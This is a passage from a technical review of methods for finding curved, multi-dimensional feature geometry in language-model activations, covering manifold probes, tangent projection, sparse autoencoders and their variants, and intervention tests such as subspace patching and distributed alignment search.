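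For dates, the stress is far below the baseline, so the structure is real. It is less clear how much of the circle's advantage over the semicircle would appear even with shuffled labels. Comparing each shape with its own shuffled-label score would show this, but Tiblias and colleagues report that score only for the best-fitting shape.

The scores were close, and in cross-validation, significance tests usually didn't separate the best shape from those ranked second to fourth. After 500 rounds of resampling the data, its lead was significant for every task but one. This shows that the ranking is stable on these prompts, but not that the best shape is correct, because more rounds of resampling can make even a tiny difference significant without adding new data.

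The exception was a task that asked only whether a month was warm or cold. Every shape except the circle received the same score, because two clusters fit on a line, a semicircle or almost any other shape. The circle failed only because labels 0 and 1 fall on the same point.

A more basic reason for close scores is that the method tests whether some linear projection of the activations has a given shape, and different projections of the same activations can have different shapes. In the ten-digit example, the first coordinate is a perfect line and the other two are a perfect circle, so both hypotheses would have a stress close to zero. The candidate shapes for time do not include a helix, so the scores would not reveal one. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that the method tests shapes rather than discovering them, and suggest that models may hold several equally valid geometries at once.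 Low stress is therefore best read as evidence that a linear readout can recover the shape from the model's activations.

Holding out whole values would also help. With at most 500 activations spread over 365 dates, a random split leaves training examples close to nearly every test date. Fitting a circle without December would test whether the fit places December between November and January.

### The Manifold Probe

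Modell avoids the list of candidate shapes by learning the shape from the data. An ordinary linear probe predicts a fixed target, such as a song's release year z. The Manifold Probe searches for functions of the year that a linear probe can predict well. It chooses a function f, weights w and a constant b to minimise

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ₁|w|² + λ₂ ∫ f″(z)² dz.

The first term is the prediction error, the second penalizes large weights, and the third penalizes functions that bend sharply. Since f = 0 would be perfectly predictable but useless, f must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. After finding the best function, the method finds the next best one that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

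This search has an exact solution. The method builds each function as a weighted sum of simple smooth pieces called splines. For any spline weights, ridge regression gives the best probe and its remaining error. This error and the bending penalty are both quadratic in the weights, so minimising their sum at a fixed variance is an eigenvalue problem. The eigenvectors, ordered from smallest to largest eigenvalue, give the functions from most to least readable.

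A second regression then predicts the activations from each function fₖ, which gives the direction uₖ in which activations move when fₖ changes. The estimated manifold is

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … .

The method separates the direction used to read a function, w, from the direction that carries it, u. It also tests directly whether the structure is flat. If years lay along a straight line, a probe could predict only the first of these functions on held-out data. In the ten-digit example, a probe could predict three.

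Modell applied the probe to Llama 2-7b, using the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and of 17,381 places in the mainland United States, and held out half of each set for testing. For release dates, the most readable function was almost exactly the year itself, which agrees with earlier work that found years to be linearly readable. But other functions were readable too. After a rotation that made five of them easier to interpret, their R² on test data at layer 16 ranged from 0.34 to 0.44. If years lay along a straight line, only one function would be readable, and the rotation would divide it among the five, so their R² values could average at most 0.2.

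Each rotated function was large for only part of the period, and together they roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. A few smooth waves can generally be recombined into a row of bumps whose width depends on the number of waves. The decade-wide bumps mostly show how finely a linear probe can resolve the date, so they don't mean that the model divides time into decades.

For places, the most readable function had a higher R² than either latitude or longitude, and three functions stood well above the rest, whereas a flat map would need only two. When Modell rotated the top 32 functions, many of them picked out individual states. A linear probe can therefore read much more from the activations than a place's two coordinates.

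The method assumes that the concept is independent of everything else about the input, which is doubtful for release dates. Suppose books are more common among the older works and songs among the newer ones. The average activation would then shift with the year partly because the mix of works changes, and an uneven shift would add a bend unrelated to time. Fitting the probe separately to songs and to books would show how much of the shape remains.

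Sample size is another limit. Modell estimates that large models may need tens of thousands of examples, and recommends reducing the activations with PCA first if fewer are available. This again risks discarding a direction that matters but varies little.

Modell also steered the model along the fitted curve. For 1,400 works, he added the vector for a target year to the activation at the last token of the title and measured how likely the model was to give a year within two years of the target. The effect peaked at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the decade of the work, and disappeared by layer 20. This is evidence that the model uses something the probe found, but it doesn't favour a curve over a line, because he didn't compare the results with steering along a single straight direction.

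### Projecting an activation onto its tangent space

A third method, from *How to track your tangent space*, needs no labels. It projects a point onto the tangent space at that point. If a feature is a fixed direction c with strength a, the point ac lies on a ray from zero. The tangent runs along that ray, so the projection leaves the point unchanged. On a circle centred at zero, the tangent at each point is perpendicular to the line from the centre, so the projection is zero.

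An activation is a sum of features, and its tangent space combines the tangent spaces of those features. For example, h = 3c + p combines a straight feature along c with a curved feature p, which lies on a circle centred at zero in a plane perpendicular to c. Projecting h onto the tangent space gives 3c and leaves p as the normal part. In this ideal case, the projection separates straight features from curved ones even if the features aren't known in advance.

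The choice of origin greatly affects whether a structure looks flat or curved. If a straight line misses the origin, the projection loses part of each point, so the line looks partly curved. A circle that isn't centred on the origin looks partly straight because the projection keeps part of each point.

A subtler problem is that tangent projection would class a circular feature as linear if the feature can also vary in strength. The points (r cos θ, r sin θ) with varying r fill part of a plane, and each point lies in its own tangent space because changing r moves it directly away from zero. The weekday circles that Engels and colleagues found may behave this way, since they looked more like cones once an intensity direction was included. Tangent projection therefore tests whether activations can be scaled up and down, which is closer to Olah's meaning of "linear" than to whether a feature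 has one dimension.

The method also needs a good estimate of the tangent space, and estimates from nearest neighbours in the activations were noisy. *How to track your tangent space* therefore mainly uses a "pushforward". It finds the directions in which the input tokens' vectors vary among their 128 nearest neighbours, then uses the model's derivatives to calculate how a small step in each direction would change the activation at a later layer.

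The first test used the small network described earlier, which adds numbers modulo 53 and reproduces a list of eight numbers. Straight features suit the list, because each entry can be larger or smaller. For addition, the network learned to place number n on two circles, at angles of 10n/53 and 19n/53 of a full turn. Smoothness can't explain these circles, since neighbouring numbers are far apart on both.

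Keeping only the tangent part of each activation preserved the list almost perfectly but reduced addition to chance, while keeping only the normal part preserved addition but badly damaged the list. The conditions favoured such a clean result, because the circles were nearly perfect and centred at zero, and the network's 16 dimensions were enough to keep all its features perpendicular.

Language models gave mixed results. The experiment split activations from three models into tangent and normal parts and passed each part through a linear readout that ranks all tokens. A good readout should rank the relevant word, such as the result of an intermediate step in a calculation, near the top. The table gives the median rank of these intermediate results, where 1 is best.

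| Part of the activation | Qwen-2.5 7B | OLMo-2 7B | LLaMA-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 35 | 7 | 7 |
| Tangent part | 6 | 26 | 17 |
| Normal part | 12,942 | 3 | 16 |

In Qwen, the tangent part gave better ranks than the whole activation, as if the projection had removed noise. In OLMo, the normal part gave the best ranks, which would fit a curved representation of numbers. In LLaMA, both parts did worse than the whole activation, so each seems to carry useful information. On tasks about typing errors and unstated associations, the tangent part improved the ranks in all three models. On facts that take two steps to infer, it improved the ranks in Qwen and worsened them in the other two.

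These differences may not reflect the geometry of the models. In OLMo, the pushforward and nearest-neighbour estimates of the tangent space had little in common, and *How to track your tangent space* suggests that the pushforward is a poor approximation in that model. With the nearest-neighbour estimate, OLMo looked more like the other models, but that tangent space contained about 98% of each activation, so the projection removed almost nothing. The arithmetic test also used only 25 prompts.

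The linear readout also adds a bias, because it can miss information that the model would have to extract nonlinearly from a curve. A poor rank for the normal part therefore doesn't show that it contains no information. The choice of origin mattered less than the theory might suggest. In LLaMA, averaged over all six tasks, the median rank for the tangent part was 19.7 when measured from zero, 20.1 from the mean activation and 23.7 from a centre fitted to the tangent spaces.

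## Finding manifolds without labels

Of the methods so far, only tangent projection doesn't need a researcher to choose a concept and label examples of it, but it doesn't show which concepts an activation contains. To discover concepts, researchers usually train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which assume features are single directions. If a feature is curved, researchers have to reassemble it from many SAE directions or use a different kind of autoencoder.

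### How a sparse autoencoder cuts up a circle

An SAE has two parts. Its encoder takes an activation x from one layer of a model and computes a non-negative number for each entry in the dictionary,

z = max(0, Ex + b),

and its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the entries' directions, weighted by these numbers:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Training minimises |x − x̂|² plus a penalty λ for every non-zero z. In practice, researchers use a smoother penalty or keep only the k largest values of z, a variant called TopK. For Mistral 7B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, Engels and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 entries on over a billion tokens.

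The penalty on active entries breaks curves into pieces. Suppose activations lie on a circle of radius 1 and the dictionary has 20 evenly spaced directions in its plane. Every point is then within 9 degrees of some direction, and using that direction alone leaves an average squared error of 0.008. Two neighbouring directions would reproduce the point exactly. But if each active entry adds a penalty of 0.01, the average error plus penalty is 0.018 with one entry and 0.02 with two. Minimizing this total therefore gives each entry its own short arc of the circle.

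Engels and colleagues trained toy SAEs on a circle. An SAE with two dictionary entries used both for every point and added a constant shift, because non-negative combinations of two directions can't reach the whole plane. With ten entries, the directions spread out around the circle and only some were active at each point. Rotating all ten together would work just as well, so the individual directions have no special meaning. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason two SAEs trained on the same data learn different entries.

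### Searching a dictionary for circles

Engels and colleagues looked for groups of entries that together represent one multi-dimensional feature. Their requirement that such a feature can't be split into simpler parts has an exact form. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into parts a and b that meet either of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be for place names.
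- The inputs fall into two separate groups, and b is always zero in one of them. Dog breeds are an example if each breed has its own direction and no two occur together.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either way. Real data rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes. Their separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, where mutual information is the number of bits that one part reveals about the other. Their mixture index is the largest share of points f that fit inside a narrow band,

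max P(|v·f + c| < 0.1 √E[(v·f + c)²]),

over all directions v and offsets c. If b is zero for half the inputs, a band along that axis holds at least half the points.

For the idealised ring of seven weekdays, the separability index is 1.95 bits, and no band holds more than two of the seven days. Both results indicate an irreducible feature. But seven tight clusters scattered at random over a plane would usually score about as well, so a good score is not evidence that the clusters form a circle or follow any order.

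The search relies on SAEs splitting a curve across many entries. If many entries lie around a circle, neighbouring entries point in similar directions, so a chain of similar entries connects the whole circle. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues linked each entry to the two others with the highest cosine similarity, dropped links below 0.5 and treated each connected set as a cluster. A flat ring of seven evenly spaced entries stays connected because neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62, but a ring of five would lose its links because the similarity is only 0.31. For each cluster, the team rebuilt activations from its entries alone and plotted the principal components.

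This produced about 2,700 clusters, of which they inspected roughly 2,000. They found circles for weekdays and months but no other clearly irreducible feature. In GPT-2, they sorted about 25,000 entries into 1,000 clusters, inspected about half, and found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. When they ranked all 1,000 clusters by a combination of the two indices, weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. A different combination put months 105th. The indices can narrow the search, but a person still has to inspect the clusters to identify the circles.

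Some details of the Mistral circles are hard to attribute to chance. "Winter" lay between December and January, and "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, although nobody had designed the search to find seasons or weekends. Engels and colleagues also found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards the next day. Gupta and colleagues did not find the time of day encoded between the points of Llama's weekday ring, so this result may not hold across models.

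### Intervening on the circles

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote 49 prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, although it also has both circles.

For Mistral and Llama, they took the activations at the day or month in the prompt, reduced them to five principal components, and fitted a linear probe that placed each day or month on a circle. They then moved an activation to another day or month's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day or month. Moving the point on the circle also usually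 worked better than swapping all five components and leaving the rest unchanged, perhaps because the rest still carried the original day or month. When they moved Mistral's activations to points inside and outside the weekday circle, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

These planes came from labelled prompts. To test the unlabelled search, Engels and colleagues repeated the weekday experiment in Mistral using the plane from the SAE cluster. They used labels only to locate the days within that plane. They subtracted the new answer's score from the original answer's, so a negative result means the intervention worked.

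| Plane, both found at layer 8 | Applied at layer 8 | Applied at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| From labelled prompts | −2.58 | 0.03 |
| From the SAE cluster | −2.01 | −2.32 |

The SAE plane was slightly less effective than the labelled plane at its own layer but much more effective two layers earlier. One explanation is that the labelled plane also fitted details specific to layer 8.

The plane therefore carries enough information to determine the day. The model may normally also use other copies of that information, which the experiment removed by averaging everything outside the plane. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few interpretable circles. Other features may have more than two dimensions, or the clustering may miss them.

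### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues give a reason why clustering might miss them, which is that SAEs can represent a manifold in three ways:

- In capture, a small fixed group of entries, no larger than the manifold's embedding dimension, reconstructs every point.
- In shattering, each entry covers its own part of the manifold, and entries rarely fire together.
- In dilution, many redundant entries fire at each point, in combinations that change gradually along the manifold.

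They use "tiling" for both shattering and dilution. They also prove that capture follows under strict conditions. Suppose k dictionary entries span the manifold's flat subspace, and no two entries in the dictionary have a cosine larger than 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. If the reconstruction is accurate, an ideal encoder must then rely almost entirely on those k entries. For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3. A ring of seven entries has neighbouring cosines of 0.62, well above that limit.

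To see which outcome occurs in practice, Bhalla and colleagues built data from 48 known manifolds. They took six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments, scaled them to the same size, and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 entries on two million data points, allowing between 3 and 25 active entries. For each manifold, they then selected the few entries that best explained its contribution, switched off the rest and measured how much of the contribution remained.

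Capture was best with about four active entries and worsened with fewer or more. Even the best capture can't have been complete, because reproducing four manifolds exactly takes between ten and eleven active entries, given their average embedding dimension of about 2.6. The test was also less crowded than a language model is likely to be, since all 48 manifolds together need only 126 dimensions.

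Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE (standard, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The types differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity or organise the dictionary. They again measured how well a limited number of entries could reconstruct each manifold, using nine concepts that included colours, ages, weekdays and years. Averaged over manifolds and SAE types, reconstruction kept improving as the number of entries rose well past the manifold's embedding dimension, which indicates dilution. On the manifold for years, most of the SAEs learned some entries that fired for years with the same last digit and others that followed the decade.

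It is less certain how many of the extra entries belong to the manifold itself. Bhalla and colleagues knew each manifold's exact contribution in the synthetic data, but not in Llama. The weekday prompts they gave Llama also varied in the time of day, so some entries may have represented the time.

### Grouping entries by when they fire

If an SAE scatters a manifold over many entries, the activations of those entries may still reveal that they belong together. Under capture they fire together, and under shattering they exclude each other. Bhalla and colleagues look for both patterns with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. They set sᵢ to 1 if entry i fires on a token and to −1 if it doesn't, and fit

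p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum counts each pair once. The number hᵢ accounts for how often entry i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct relation between two entries, given the state of all the others. If Jᵢⱼ is 0.5, switching on entry j multiplies the odds that entry i fires by e², or about 7.4. If it is −0.5, the odds shrink by the same factor.

Without conditioning on the other entries, two entries could appear coupled just because a third feature, such as the topic, triggers both. After fitting the couplings, Bhalla and colleagues divide the entries into groups with strong couplings, positive or negative. They then use PCA to check whether each group's activations span only a few dimensions.

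Bhalla and colleagues compared this method with four simpler measures of similarity, using the top three entries for each of three concepts (colours, weekdays and temperature). A good measure should be high within a concept and low between concepts. The Ising couplings and the conditional probability of firing together separated the concepts most clearly, while the cosine similarity of the entries' directions failed. They explain that entries which capture a subspace can be perpendicular, and entries covering neighbouring parts of a curve need not point in similar directions.

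Nine entries are too few to rule out clustering by direction. On a ring of seven, the entries for Monday, Wednesday and Friday have low or negative cosines with one another, and the entries that would connect them are missing. How the three were chosen may also have mattered, because each new entry in the reconstruction tests had to explain variance left over by earlier ones, which favours entries pointing in different directions. The comparison also doesn't show that the Ising model is worth its extra complexity, because the simpler conditional probability did about as well.

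On a full SAE dictionary, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group nobody was looking for, which seems to track measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call this kind of recovery unreliable, because entries that respond to several concepts obscure the pattern.

Mutual exclusion is especially hard to establish for rare entries. If two unrelated entries each fire on one token in a thousand, they should fire together about once in a million tokens. A sample of a million tokens has a 37% chance of containing no such overlap, so finding none is almost no evidence that the entries belong to the same manifold.

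### Units with several dimensions

Grouping is necessary only because each SAE entry has a single direction. Several newer methods learn multi-dimensional units from the start.

The ten-dimensional regions that Shafran and colleagues use to describe activations come from a mixture of factor analysers. Each region k has a centre μₖ and its own directions of variation, the columns of Wₖ:

x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz.

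The method assumes that each activation comes from one region, and fits the regions to maximize the probability of the observed activations. It approximates a curve with a series of short, flat pieces. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, broader themes such as emotions span several neighbouring regions. For 61% of 670 regions, a language model judged that at least one of the three nearest regions shared its theme.

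In Shafran and colleagues' tests, annotators found 96% of the method's reconstructions interpretable, weighted by the size of each part, compared with 29% for SAEs. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a language model judged the SAE entries from published descriptions, while people judged the positions within regions from nearby examples. On a benchmark that tests whether a method can isolate and change a single attribute, the regions scored 85.7 for continents in Gemma, against 71.7 for SAEs. For countries, the scores were 60.0 and 56.1. The researchers fitted these regions to the benchmark's training data, which may have given the regions an advantage. In Gemma, steering towards a region's centre achieved roughly twice the median score of steering with SAE entries, but prompting the model worked better still.

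The mixture assigns each activation to one region, so it needs many regions if activations are sums of features. It needs 84 to represent every combination of seven weekdays and twelve months, whereas a method that adds features needs only 19 points.

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use units that add up squared projections:

z = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + … .

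For a circle of radius 1 centred at zero in the plane of v₁ and v₂, setting both λs to 1 gives z = 1 at every point on the circle, because cos² + sin² = 1. One unit can therefore detect all seven weekdays, and projecting the activation onto v₁ and v₂ shows which day it is. Squaring discards the sign, so x and −x give the same output.

These autoencoders rebuild the products of all pairs of coordinates in x, on the assumption that a sparse sum of units can reproduce them. Dooms and colleagues measured their reconstruction error in the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. Error was lower when units combined a few directions than when each had only one, and lowest when the number of directions was unlimited. With restricted combinations, five dimensions captured most units well, but without the restriction, most units used nearly all the available dimensions. The low dimension therefore results partly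 from the restriction and isn't independent evidence for low-dimensional features.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) divides the dictionary into blocks of directions and limits the number of active blocks. Within an active block, the coordinates can take any value, positive or negative, so two directions are enough to represent a circle. The method assumes that each concept has its own low-dimensional flat subspace and that only a few concepts are present at once.

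Fel and colleagues tested their block method on artificial sums of known manifolds, measuring how much of each manifold's variance the best-matching unit recovered. Three versions of the method scored 0.93 to 0.97, compared with 0.53 for an SAE and 0.38 for a mixture of local regions. The data matched the block method's assumptions, and the SAE's low score was almost inevitable because a single direction can capture at most half of a circle's variance. The mixture scored low because it averages the regions' contributions, and adding them instead raised its score to 0.88.

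The tests on real networks used vision models, so the results may not carry over to language. The tests on DINOv3, an image model, compared dictionaries by how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. Blocks save bits because one label identifies several directions. Specifying 10 active blocks out of 10,000 takes about 111 bits, while 30 active entries out of 30,000 take about 338. The shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four dimensions.

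Fel and colleagues also measured each block's stable rank, which is its total variance divided by the variance along its strongest direction. The average levelled off near 3, even when blocks could use 16 dimensions. Like the participation ratio, stable rank can be well above the intrinsic dimension. For example, one block in InceptionV1, an older image model, tracked the orientation of curves through a full turn, which forms a loop of intrinsic dimension 1. Three pairs of waves carried 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variance, so the loop spanned at least six dimensions. If each pair splits its variance evenly, the stable rank is about 3.4, which is above the intrinsic dimension but below the number of dimensions the loop spans.

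### Checking a group before believing it

An unsupervised search produces thousands of plots, and some will look meaningful by chance. If the points for the seven weekdays are scattered at random around a centre, they fall into calendar order, in either direction, once in 360 times. Inspecting four plots of the same seven points raises the chance of seeing that order at least once to about 1 in 90. For the twelve months, the chance in a single plot is 1 in 20 million, so finding the months in order is much stronger evidence of real structure than finding the weekdays in order.

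A newly discovered concept has no such order to check against. The researcher looks at examples and then thinks of a description that fits them, as with the group for scientific imprecision. To test the description, the researcher can write it down, ask someone else to rank new passages by it, and check whether the group's activations follow that ranking. A false discovery would fit the original examples but not the new ones.

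The search also needs a baseline. Shuffling each entry's activations across tokens independently preserves how often the entry fires but destroys its relations with other entries, so any groups the Ising method still finds are false. Shuffling doesn't change the entries' directions, so for clusters based on direction, a better baseline is to run the same plots and indices on random groups of entries with similar firing rates.

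The shape should also be visible in the original activations. If only one entry in a group fires at a time, reconstructions from that group lie on separate rays, whatever the shape of the data. Engels and colleagues avoided this problem by projecting Mistral's original activations onto the SAE plane, where the weekdays still formed a circle. Bhalla and colleagues found that projecting onto the subspace spanned by a group's entries showed the shape more faithfully than reconstructing from the entries' activations.

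A real group should reappear when the autoencoder is retrained, even if its individual entries don't. When Dooms and colleagues varied only the sparsity penalty, individual units agreed by 15–50%, while the subspaces spanned by the whole dictionaries agreed by more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity. Bhalla and colleagues compared different types of SAE and found the same pattern, with directions matching weakly but activations on a given manifold matching strongly. Agreement across a whole dictionary doesn't validate any particular group, so a test of one group should compare that group's own subspace across training runs.

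Finally, moving an activation within the group's subspace should change the model's output in the way the description predicts. Engels and colleagues did this for weekdays, while Dooms and colleagues leave causal tests of their units to future work.

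## Testing by intervention whether the model uses the structure

A probe can read information that the model never uses, because later layers act on an activation only through their own weights. If a feature moves the activation along a direction u, and Wu = 0 for every later weight matrix W, a probe can read the feature perfectly even though changing it would not change the output. Less extreme cases are common. The feature may be a by-product of word statistics, which arrange months in a circle even in models that do no computation with months. It may also be left over from an earlier step, or correlate with another feature that the model does use.

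*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) gives an example from a 160-million-parameter model that, at one stage of its training, did worse than chance on a forced-choice test with repeated names. One suspected cause was a direction, readable by a linear probe, that encodes whether a name has appeared before. If so, removing the direction should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290, and to 0.230 when the researchers subtracted four times the direction's contribution.

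### Ablating a subspace

Let U be a matrix whose r columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. The matrix P = UUᵀ then picks out the part of an activation h that lies in the subspace. Mean ablation replaces this part with its average over many inputs, where μ is the average activation:

h′ = h − P(h − μ)

Replacing the part of h in the plane with its average moves every day on the weekday circle to the centre, so nothing in the plane distinguishes Monday from Thursday. Some researchers instead set that part to zero, using h′ = h − Ph, where P projects onto the plane. This also removes the average, which later layers may depend on.

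In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) ablated subspaces to zero in small two-layer transformers that complete strings of nested brackets. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes partly recovered the number of open brackets (a correlation of 0.67) and the distance between two brackets in the nesting (0.35). Removing the direction for the number of open brackets had no effect in the harder versions of the task. The table compares the accuracy lost from removing the distance subspace with the accuracy lost from removing random subspaces of the same size.

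| Dimensions removed, out of 64 | Distance subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 0.46 | 0.75 |

By contrast, blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cost 0.97, while blocking a random link cost 0.01.

The model may still use the distance subspace earlier. Sharma and colleagues fitted their probes to the output of the final block, where attention has already found the matching bracket, so an ablation there would come too late to affect the search. When they removed the same directions from the queries and keys, which determine where attention goes, the share of attention on the right bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They don't report a comparison with random directions for that test, but they too conclude that attention probably uses this geometry. An ablation that has no effect therefore shows only that the model doesn't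 need the subspace from that layer onwards.

The random comparison is also a much weaker test in a large model. In a model with d dimensions, a random r-dimensional subspace contains on average r/d of the squared length of any given direction. For r = 8, that is 12.5% in these 64-dimensional transformers but only 0.2% in a model with 4,096 dimensions. Intervening on almost any subspace in which activations vary would therefore do more damage than intervening on a random one. A fairer comparison would be a subspace with the same number of dimensions and a similar variance, such as one for an unrelated concept.

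### Patching a subspace from another input

Patching replaces the part of h in the subspace with the same part of hₛ, an activation from a second, "source" prompt:

h′ = h + P(hₛ − h)

Patching is a stricter test than ablation because the answer must change to a particular new one, whereas many kinds of damage can make a model less accurate. If the original prompt asks for the day two days after Monday and the source prompt mentions Thursday, patching the day should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday.

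A patch can fail if it covers too few dimensions. On the weekday circle, Monday is at (1, 0) and Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43). Replacing only Monday's first coordinate with Thursday's gives (−0.90, 0), whose angle is halfway between Thursday and Friday. Replacing both coordinates gives Thursday exactly.

### Distributed alignment search

Instead of taking the subspace from a probe, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learn it from the effect of patching. Their method, distributed alignment search, has four steps:

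1. Write down an algorithm that the model might follow, with an intermediate variable V, such as the day named in the prompt.
2. For each pair of a base prompt b and a source prompt s, work out the algorithm's answer to b if V took its value from s.
3. Keep the model's weights fixed and adjust U by gradient descent until patching that subspace from s into b produces the predicted answer as often as possible.
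4. Score the subspace by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the patched model gives the predicted answer.

In symbols, the third step minimises

Σ loss(model's answer to b, patched from s along U; algorithm's answer to b with V from s),

where the sum runs over the training pairs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the underlying hypothesis as a division of the activation into one subspace for each variable and a remainder that has no effect on behaviour.

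A tiny network shows why the search needs to rotate the coordinates. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, rotates them by 20 degrees to get two hidden numbers, and outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The hidden numbers are −0.34 and 0.94 for the inputs (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for (1, 1). Copying the first hidden number from the (1, 1) case into the (0, 1) case gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false". It should have become "true" if the first hidden number stood for the first input. Rotating the hidden numbers back by 20 degrees before the swap gives the right result, because each coordinate then holds exactly one input.

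In a larger network that judges whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, a learned subspace reached an accuracy of 100%, while the best alignment with individual neurons reached 73%. The search also found a subspace with a perfect score in a BERT model that judges whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But Geiger and colleagues then ran a second search inside that subspace and could split it almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. The subspace that seemed to represent implication therefore held the two words' identities, from which later layers could compute the implication.

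The search can also produce a high score when the model doesn't use the structure. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks that performed at chance. It found nothing in small networks, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. They also scored their main results on the same pairs they had used to train the search. Anyone using the method on a large model should therefore test on new pairs and repeat the search on an untrained copy.

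The original method requires the researcher to set the number of dimensions, while a later one, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used the later method to look for the carry in written addition. In two versions of a language model, the search selected about half of the 4,096 dimensions, but patching them gave the predicted answer for only one of 64 new pairs in one version and eight in the other. Overfitting is a likely reason, because choosing a subspace that large means fitting about four million numbers, and the search had only 1,024 training pairs. The failure therefore doesn't rule out that the model represents the carry.

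In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) applied the search to questions about weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B. At the last token, they could patch either the starting day or the number of days to add with over 95% accuracy just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, and the answer with nearly 100% accuracy just after it. But probes couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25, even though the starting day formed a circle at its own, earlier token. The model therefore seems to do the addition without rotating around the weekday circle. This is compatible with Engels and colleagues' experiments, which changed answers by moving a day's activation around its circle, because the addition can take the day from the circle as input without being a rotation.

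The weekday score isn't evidence of low dimension either, because the best subspace had eight dimensions, and the averages for seven days always fit in six dimensions.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can produce the predicted answer by activating a route that the model doesn't normally use. Their smallest example turns an input x into three hidden numbers (x, 0, x), then computes

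y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃,

so the output equals the input. Only h₃ carries the signal. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is always 0, although changing it would matter.

We can patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The two activations, (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the direction carried the input. But the activations differ along this direction because of h₁, while the patch changes the output through h₂, setting it to 2, a value that no input to the network produces.

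To look for the same effect in GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues used sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before saying whom John gave something to, so the right next word is "Mary". They used alignment search to find a direction meant to encode which name comes first, once in a feed-forward layer and once in the residual stream. They then measured how much patching along each direction reduced the model's preference for the right name, where a reduction of more than 100% means that the preference reversed. As a check, they removed the part of each direction that later weights map to zero. The feed-forward layer has a large space of such directions because its output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768.

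| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The learned direction without the ignored part | 14% | 127% |

The direction passes the check in the residual stream, but most of the effect disappears in the feed-forward layer, and patching that whole layer does nothing useful.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the check would also reject the direction (0, 0, 1) in the toy network, which does carry the input. Removing the part that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8. But the patching formula assumes a direction of length 1, and after rescaling, the patch raises the output all the way to 5. The illusory direction gives the same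 result, because what remains of it is also a multiple of (0, 2, 1). The check therefore can't separate the two directions when there is only one output number. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the output matrix leaves 768 dimensions in which they can differ.

Wu and colleagues also note that the feed-forward direction flipped the answer in only about 4% of cases, which they count as a null result. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components can contribute to the same behavior, so a large shift in preference matters even without a flip. The whole-layer result seems more decisive than either argument. If replacing everything in a layer has no useful effect, an effective direction within that layer probably works by creating a combination of activations that doesn't normally occur. The two teams agree about the residual stream, where the learned direction flipped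 about 75% of answers in one study and 70% in the other.

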